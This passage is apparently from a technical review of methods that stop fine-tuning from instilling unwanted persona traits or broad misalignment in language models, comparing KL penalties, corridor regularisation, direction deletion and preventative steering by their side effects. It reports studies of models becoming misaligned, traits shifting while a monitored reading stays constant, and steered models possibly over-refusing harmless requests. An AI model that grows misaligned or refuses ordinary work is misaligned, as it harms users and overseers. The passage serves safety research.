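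A broad penalty can also protect behaviour that a narrow one does not. If a developer computed the KL penalty on ordinary conversations, it would discourage a loss of warmth or sensible refusal, because either loss would change the model's answers. A penalty on malice would do so only if the loss also changed the reading for malice. Liu and colleagues compared the two methods' side effects only by accuracy on number sequences, so their result shows the main disadvantage of KL regularisation but not this possible benefit.

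### How far the corridor result generalises

Corridor regularisation lowered Qwen's accuracy by no more than 0.14 points for any of five animal preferences, but it lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's by 3.5 to 4.3 points for all five. In Llama, ordinary fine-tuning had noticeably strengthened only the preference for owls, so for the other four animals the model would have lost accuracy with almost nothing to prevent. The researchers measured accuracy on the training sequences, which does not show how well the model would continue new ones.

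The experiments do not show that anchoring or a band reduces the loss of legitimate behaviour. Liu and colleagues compared the corridor with an anchored penalty that had no band and with a plain penalty on the reading itself. In Qwen's owl runs, all three left the owl preference near 2% and accuracy near 99.7%. The simple model explains this result, because the original reading of −0.61 was close to zero compared with 7.71 after ordinary fine-tuning, so pulling the reading to zero was almost the same as pulling it back to its start. The choice of penalty should matter more when the original model already shows the trait strongly, for example when it is already sycophantic.

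Qwen's behaviour changed during training with the corridor, even though the reading stayed constant. Before fine-tuning, Qwen mentioned tigers in 7.9% of its answers about animals. Afterwards, it mentioned them in 2.2%, although the average drift ended almost exactly at zero. Losing a preference for tigers is harmless, but a wanted trait could fade in the same way without changing the monitored reading.

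The corridor penalty also counteracted a fall in the trait, as in the earlier table. When the training data were computer code instead of number sequences, ordinary fine-tuning lowered Qwen's owl preference from 1.13% to 0.42%, but fine-tuning with the penalty raised it to 1.72%. If the trait had been sycophancy, the penalty would have undone an improvement.

Two controls tested whether the choice of direction mattered. Ordinary fine-tuning produced an owl preference of 15.4% in these runs, and penalising a random direction at right angles to the owl reading left it at 13.0%. But penalising a reading built from the same questions with the animal labels shuffled reduced it to 2.6%, nearly as low as with the correct reading. A rough direction may therefore be enough to suppress a trait, so successful suppression is weak evidence that the direction represents only that trait.

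### Deleting the direction during training

A developer can avoid choosing λ by deleting the direction throughout fine-tuning. Casademunt and colleagues introduced this approach in 2025 as concept ablation fine-tuning, and Nadaf's removal of the persona subspace works the same way.

In the worked example, deleting the direction lowers the wanted reading by 1.2 during training. Much of that loss should reverse once training ends and the developer stops deleting the direction, because the training loss did not directly push the weights to change that component. The effect on learning may last longer, since the later layers have to learn the task without any information from that direction. They may also respond differently when the component returns.

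Deleting a persona direction cannot overshoot as subtracting a fixed amount can, because once the projection is zero, deleting it again changes nothing. Nadaf points to this difference when discussing Drake and Eberstadt's experiments. In those experiments, deleting the direction cut broad misalignment from 21.4% to 9.8% in a 32-billion-parameter model, whereas trying to steer training away from the persona made a smaller model worse.

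Some of the evidence on lost task performance comes from the developers of a rival method. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) compares concept ablation with GRASP, which removes an unwanted direction from the gradients used to update the model's weights. On a test of writing insecure code, the original model scored 39.9 and ordinary fine-tuning raised this to 93.9. GRASP scored 92.3 with no measured misalignment, and both versions of concept ablation scored lower. On subtly harmful medical advice, however, one version of ablation scored 2.85 out of 5 for following the task, higher than ordinary fine-tuning. But misalignment in that experiment was below 3% even without a restraint, and both tasks again consisted of bad behaviour.

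Liu and colleagues also tried correcting the weight updates. Before each update, they predicted the drift it would cause, and if the drift fell outside the corridor, they changed the update just enough to bring the drift back to the edge. This lowered Qwen's owl preference from 15.4% to 0.34%. Nadaf's deletion of a persona subspace from the weight updates had almost no effect, perhaps because that method did not account for how each update would change the reading. For Llama's tiger preference, however, Liu and colleagues' correction still lowered accuracy by 3.45 points, almost as much as the corridor penalty's 3.50.

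Deletion can also leave much of the unwanted effect in place. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that using concept ablation to delete five directions at the middle layer only modestly reduced the biases that narrow fine-tuning leaves in a model's activations. As with the 20 blocked latents, a few directions at one layer may not account for every way the model can produce the same behaviour.

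How much deletion harms performance on a task depends on whether the task needs what the developer deletes. *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable* (2026) tests this in ClinicalBERT, a model of medical text, by blocking sparse autoencoder latents during fine-tuning on a clinical prediction task. Blocking latents related to mortality made the predictions worse, while blocking the same number of latents related to artefacts in the data made them better. A similar experiment on personas could delete the sycophancy direction while training one copy of a model on warm replies and another on arithmetic. If the deletion made the first copy learn much less but not the second, warmth would depend on the deleted direction.

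## What preventative steering costs

In preventative steering, the developer adds the unwanted direction during fine-tuning, instead of penalising or deleting it, and stops adding it afterwards. Researchers have measured its side effects directly. The method mostly preserves general knowledge and coherent text, but it can change how often a model refuses, and it stopped a model from learning arithmetic through reinforcement learning. None of the tests measured warmth or fiction writing.

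### Why adding a trait can remove it

Let *h* be the activation that the weights produce and *h*∗ the one that best suits the training data. During preventative steering, the later layers receive *h* + α*v*, so in the simple model training minimises

½|*h* + α*v* − *h*∗|²

The minimum is at *h* = *h*∗ − α*v*. The weights have learned to cancel the added vector, and they go on cancelling it after the developer removes it. The reading on *v* is then lower by α than the data alone would have made it, and the reading on a wanted direction *w* is lower by

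α(*v·w*)

With a cosine of 0.6, preventative steering lowers the wanted reading by 1.2 at α = 2 and by 2.4 at α = 4. It has no limit like that of a plain direction penalty, which could lower the wanted reading by at most 1.2 in the earlier example because it stops pushing once the unwanted reading reaches zero.

Whether preventative steering lowers the trait below its original level depends on the training data. Suppose the original model's reading on *v* is 1.5 and the data would raise it to 2. With α = 0.5, the added vector supplies the whole shift, so training doesn't move the weights along *v* and the model finishes at 1.5. Clean data wouldn't shift the reading, so training offsets the same vector and leaves the model below 1.5 once the vector is removed.

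| Strength α | Data that raise *v* by 0.5: final reading | Change in *w* from the original | Clean data: final reading | Change in *w* from the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | +0.3 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.0 | −0.3 |
| 2 | 0.0 | −0.9 | −0.5 | −1.2 |

Most datasets contain a mix of harmless and bad examples. Because the developer adds the same steering vector at every token, a steering strength that suits the worst examples will be too high for the harmless ones.

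Warm examples in the training data also protect warmth less under preventative steering than under a penalty, where any loss of warmth raises the task loss. In preventative steering, the added vector supplies some warmth through its overlap with *w*, so the warm answers stay probable even as the weights contribute less warmth. The shortfall appears only when the developer removes the vector, so a low training loss is not evidence that the model has kept the trait.

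Real models may cancel only part of the vector, so both readings would fall by less. Later layers could also become less sensitive to *v*, so that removing it changes little. The calculation shows only the effect of full compensation, so experiments are needed to measure how much models actually compensate.

### Overshoot on harmless data

In follow-up experiments in 2025, the team that introduced persona vectors tested preventative steering on harmless data. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical answers with mistakes, on normal medical answers and on answers the model generated itself. They added the persona vector at every layer and tried a range of strengths.

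The self-generated answers are the clearest test, because training a model on its own output should change it very little. Without steering, neither harmless dataset made the model more evil, sycophantic or prone to hallucination. With steering, the sycophancy and hallucination scores fell from their original levels to about zero. The evil score was already close to zero and stayed there.

The simple model predicts this overshoot. MMLU accuracy barely changed, and the researchers concluded that steering was unlikely to harm performance on clean data, at least by that measure.

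A sycophancy score near zero could come from a model that corrects mistakes kindly, or from one that has become curt and disagrees with users who are right. The researchers showed that the unwanted trait can fall below its starting level, but they did not measure whether wanted behaviours, such as kindness and agreeing with users who are right, decline with it.

### Learning new facts

Harmless training data can also strengthen an unwanted trait. True facts about recent events resemble invented ones in that nothing in a model's earlier training supports either. Training the model on many new facts might therefore make it more likely to make unsupported claims.

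To test this, the same team used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to write 1,000 facts about events after Qwen's training data ended, with 20 differently worded question-and-answer conversations for each. They trained Qwen on the conversations and tested it with new wordings of the questions. Fine-tuning increased hallucination, so they compared preventative and inference-time steering at the strengths that brought the hallucination score back to its original level of about 20.

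| Condition | Accuracy on the new facts | Share of the gain from training kept |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 6% | – |
| Fine-tuning without steering | 93% | 100% |
| Preventative steering, coefficient 1.25 | 79% | 84% |
| Inference-time steering, coefficient 2 | 37% | 36% |

Both methods suppressed hallucination equally, so the comparison is fair in the sense set out earlier. Preventative steering lowered accuracy by 14 points, and inference-time steering lowered it by 56. Inference-time steering also substantially reduced MMLU accuracy, while preventative steering largely preserved it.

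A loss of 14 points still matters, and it did not show up in the MMLU scores. The model may have failed to learn some facts, or it may have learned them but become less likely to state them. Counting how often it declined to answer would help distinguish these explanations, but the researchers reported only whether its answers matched the facts.

### Refusals can change while MMLU stays still

A model that has become more reluctant to state facts might also refuse more requests. Tang and colleagues tested how preventative steering affects refusals of harmful requests. They fine-tuned three models on data showing either sycophancy or hallucination and added the matching vector at one layer, with coefficients from 0 to 3. One of their measures was the attack success rate, the share of HarmBench's harmful requests that a model carried out.

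| Model | HarmBench success, hallucination steering from 0 to 3 | Hallucination score at 3 | HarmBench success, sycophancy steering from 0 to 3 | Sycophancy score at 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.0% → 22.0% | 94.6 | 8.2% → 11.9% | 27.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.3% → 4.4% | 77.3 | 20% → 14% | 59.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 91.2% → 6.3% | 70.0 | 48% → 48% | 76.4 |

Hallucination steering cut attack success by 39 to 85 points, while MMLU scores varied by no more than 2.1 points within any sweep. Most of the drop in attack success came at coefficients up to 1.25, where the hallucination score was still above 96. Refusals therefore changed at much lower coefficients than hallucination, the trait the vector was meant to suppress.

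Son and colleagues found that safety refusals overlap with refusals for lack of knowledge, which may explain this. A hallucination vector probably points away from admitting ignorance, so a model that learns to cancel it might decline more requests of both kinds. Tang and colleagues did not test this explanation. They also did not test a random vector, so some of the effect could come from adding any vector at all.

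The fine-tuning data explain some of the difference between the two traits. Without steering, attack success was 61 to 91% after training on the hallucination data but 8 to 48% after training on the sycophancy data. The hallucination data seem to have weakened refusal, and steering may have mainly prevented that damage. Tang and colleagues did not measure attack success in the original models, so it is unclear whether the steered models were more or less vulnerable to attack than the originals.

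Sycophancy steering had mixed effects on the safety benchmarks. In Qwen2.5-14B, the attack success rate on HarmBench ended at its starting value, and the harmfulness score on StrongREJECT, another set of harmful requests, fell from 67% to 61%. But compliance with the unsafe prompts in XSTest rose from 42% to 59%. In Llama, attack success on HarmBench rose, while compliance with unsafe XSTest prompts fell from 8.5% to about 6.5%. Each figure comes from a single training run with no confidence interval, so the smaller changes may be noise.

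Tang and colleagues did not use XSTest's harmless prompts, so they did not measure over-refusal. The fall in attack success from 72.3% to 4.4% could mean that Qwen became better at recognising harm, or that it would also refuse harmless requests, such as how to store cleaning products safely. The second possibility is hard to dismiss because there is a trade-off between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones.

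The fine-tuned trait was also much harder to remove than on clean data. Training had raised the trait scores to between 89 and 100, and most stayed high even at the strongest setting. In the simple model, these data may have pushed the trait up by more than the added vector could offset. The follow-up experiments also steered at every layer, while Tang and colleagues steered at one, so their coefficients are not directly comparable.

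### Comparison with other training-time defences

Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, compared preventative steering with other ways to stop narrow training from causing broad misalignment. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and its 32B version on insecure code or on subtly harmful legal, medical or security advice. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights fixed.

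Preventative steering added an evil vector with α = 5, and KL regularisation computed its penalty on the training data. Interleaving mixed an extra 5% of harmless examples into the training data. The best version of interleaving used examples to which misaligned models assigned much lower probability than the original model did. It left out refusals, because including too many made answers to ordinary questions incoherent.

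Inoculation prompting works like preventative steering but uses a system prompt instead of a vector. During training, the developer uses the prompt to tell the model that it is evil and malicious, then removes the prompt afterwards.

In the table below, the first three columns of results show the 7B model's scores averaged over the four harmful datasets. The last two come from separate training on two harmless tasks. One is altered arithmetic, in which symbols swap meanings, so a plus sign might mean multiplication. The other is answering questions in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers.

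| Defence | Misaligned answers to general questions | Incoherent answers to general questions | Harmful answers on the trained subject | Altered arithmetic correct | Faroese answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 18.1% | 35.7% | 34.0% | 41.6% |
| Preventative steering | 0.8% | 4.1% | 22.8% | 35.3% | 48.8% |
| KL regularisation | 1.6% | 1.3% | 19.2% | 0.3% | 44.6% |
| Selected harmless examples | 1.0% | 13.4% | 36.3% | 35.7% | 40.3% |
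| Inoculation prompt | 11.5% | 14.0% | 34.6% | 35.6% | 43.0% |

Preventative steering almost eliminated broad misalignment without reducing accuracy on either harmless task. KL regularisation was nearly as effective against misalignment but prevented the model from learning the altered arithmetic. That task requires answers to which the original model assigns very low probability, and the penalty discourages such answers. Liu and colleagues found a milder version of the same problem on number sequences.

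The improvement in Faroese was consistent across five training seeds. Accuracy rose from 40.7% to 48.9%, and the gain grew with steering strength. Kaczér and colleagues suggest that the vector may reduce overfitting. They did not repeat the test with a random vector, so it is unclear whether the gain depended on the evil direction.

Preventative steering reduced learning when the training task was harmful, and the size of the loss varied by subject. With steering, the 7B model wrote insecure code in 51% of answers, about as often as without it. Harmful medical answers fell from 52% to 30%, and harmful legal answers from 23% to 4%. In the 32B model, harmful medical answers fell from 64% to 3%.

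One possible reason is that giving bad advice depends more on the evil direction than writing flawed code does. A developer would be glad for a model to lose the ability to give bad advice, but the same mechanism could affect legitimate tasks. If a novelist trained a model on stories full of villains, the vector would supply some of the malice during training, and the model might write villains with too little malice afterwards.

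A lower steering strength would have avoided much of this loss. With α = 1, the 7B model trained on medical advice gave misaligned answers to 2.5% of general questions, compared with 19.8% without steering, and still gave harmful medical answers 53% of the time. Raising α to 5 cut misalignment by only another 2.3 points but reduced harmful medical answers by 23 points. On the legal data, task learning fell from 23% to 14% even at α = 1, so no single strength gave the best trade-off for every dataset.

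When the model trained on code with steering at the low strength of α = 1, 55% of its answers to general questions were incoherent, compared with 19% without steering and 3% at α = 5. Kaczér and colleagues do not explain the increase. Models trained on code often answer ordinary questions in code, and a judge might rate such answers as incoherent. Each strength had only one training run, so chance may also have contributed.

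Kaczér and colleagues also tried interleaving the training data with answers written by the original model. This best preserved what the model learned from the harmful datasets, although it removed less incoherence than steering did. In the 32B model, it cut average misalignment from 30% to 5% and incoherence from 8% to 2%, while harmful answers on the trained subjects fell only from 44% to 43% on average. The method resembles the earlier suggestion of adding villain scenes written by the original model to protect its fiction. However, the answers added in this study covered general requests, and the researchers did not test whether they protected any particular wanted trait.

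### Failure under reinforcement learning

The harmless tasks above used supervised fine-tuning, in which the training data supply the correct answers. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and training reinforces those that earn a high reward. Developers often use reinforcement learning to shape a model's tone and helpfulness, so a failure in this setting matters for more than arithmetic tasks.

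Kaczér and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct in this way on 1,000 GSM8K problems. Training without steering raised its accuracy from 66.3% to 90.7%. Steering with the evil vector at α = 1 eliminated this gain, leaving accuracy at 66.0%. At α = 5, accuracy fell to 38.3%. These are averages over three seeds, and the steered results varied by about 10 points between seeds.

This probably happens because the vector interferes with the answers the model learns from. Supervised training provides the correct answer however badly the vector disrupts the model, but in reinforcement learning the model learns from its own answers, and if few of them are correct, it gets little reward to learn from. By the end of training at α = 1, the model solved none of the training problems, compared with about 93% without steering.

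The evil role itself does not seem to be what impeded learning, because a model trained with the inoculation prompt reached 91.0%. The prompt may have disrupted the text less than the vector did. Interleaving also preserved learning, and KL regularisation at its weakest setting reduced final accuracy by only 3 points. Preventative steering's good results on supervised tasks therefore do not indicate how much it would impair learning in reinforcement learning.

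### Losing the ability to portray a bad character

These comparisons do not show whether a restrained model can still portray malice on request. Nadaf provides some evidence on this, using a different restraint. Nadaf identified a small subspace shared by the weight changes in three misaligned models, then prevented a new fine-tune from writing to it.

Nadaf scored how well the model could depict a capable bad author on request, based on the probabilities of suitable continuations. The restraint reduced this score by 62%, from 9.31 to 3.50. An equivalent restraint on a random subspace gave a score of 9.56, so the loss was specific to the subspace linked to misalignment.

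The benefit was small by comparison. Judged misalignment fell from 22.6% to 20.9%, and a more sensitive probability measure gave borderline evidence of an improvement. Of these studies, this one comes closest to testing villain writing after a training-time restraint, and its result is discouraging. But the restraint acted on weight changes rather than on a persona direction in the activations. Nadaf also tested it at only one strength and did not have a judge assess any fiction, so the result cannot be used to estimate how much legitimate behaviour is lost to preventative steering.

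### Why subtracting the direction can backfire

Subtracting a trait's direction during training can strengthen the trait, although inference-time steering uses the same subtraction to suppress it. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) fine-tuned all the weights of Qwen2.5-7B on bad medical advice while steering its activations away from a misalignment direction. Misalignment rose from about 24% to 51%, which Nadaf cites as evidence against using this method to suppress a trait.

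The 51% figure comes from one training seed. The current version of the paper reports three seeds, across which average misalignment rose from 24.2% to 49.7%. The increase was between 23 and 27 points for every seed, so it does not come from one unusual run. Steering with random vectors of the same length gave rates of 15.5 to 19.4%, at or below the rate without steering, so the rise depends on the vector's direction, not just on disturbing the model.

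The sign of the intervention explains the result. If the developer subtracts β*v* during training, the weights must produce *h* = *h*∗ + β*v* so that the later layers still receive the *h*∗ that the data require. When the subtraction stops, the reading on *v* is β higher than it would otherwise have been. Drake and Eberstadt give essentially this explanation and call their result the mirror image of preventative steering. By the same arithmetic, subtracting a sycophancy direction during training should make the model more flattering afterwards, and also warmer if warmth overlaps with that direction.

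Deletion does not have this problem, because the reading stays at zero whatever the weights produce. Drake and Eberstadt used deletion while training a 32B model on insecure code with LoRA. Misalignment was 1.6%, compared with 4.8% without a restraint and 4.4% when they deleted a random direction. The model kept most of the narrow task, writing insecure code in 8.0% of its code answers, against 10.4% with the random deletion. They trained only one model per condition.

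Their separate result, a fall from 21.4% to 9.8%, came from deleting the direction after training, so it is evidence about inference-time intervention, not deletion during training.

The training method affects whether fine-tuning moves the model along the persona direction. After training on the same insecure code, the 32B model gave misaligned answers 3.4% of the time with LoRA and 0.3% of the time with full fine-tuning. The cosine between the change in activations and the persona direction was 0.17 with the smallest LoRA update and −0.10 with full fine-tuning. By the simple model, adding the persona vector during full fine-tuning would only overshoot, because the data were not pushing the model towards the persona.

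Full fine-tuning is not safe in general. The same 32B model gave misaligned answers about 22% of the time after full fine-tuning on bad medical advice. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that a low-capacity method like LoRA uses the persona as a shortcut for learning insecure code, whereas full fine-tuning can learn the task separately. Bad medical advice may be close enough to general misalignment that even full fine-tuning produces both.

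From this they conclude that removing a persona direction suits data whose harm is hidden, such as insecure code, but can backfire on openly harmful advice. The evidence does not establish this, because the successful experiment deleted the direction while the unsuccessful one subtracted it, and the two also differed in data, training method and model size. Nadaf deleted a persona subspace while training on bad advice with LoRA, and misalignment fell to zero, so openly harmful data alone are not enough to make deletion backfire.

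A fair test would add, subtract and delete the same direction on the same data, once with LoRA and once with full fine-tuning. It would use both a harmful and a harmless dataset, because overshoot is easiest to see when the data would not otherwise shift the model along that direction. After removing the vector, the test would score the model's warmth, its responses to harmless requests and its villain scenes to measure how much wanted behaviour it loses under each operation.
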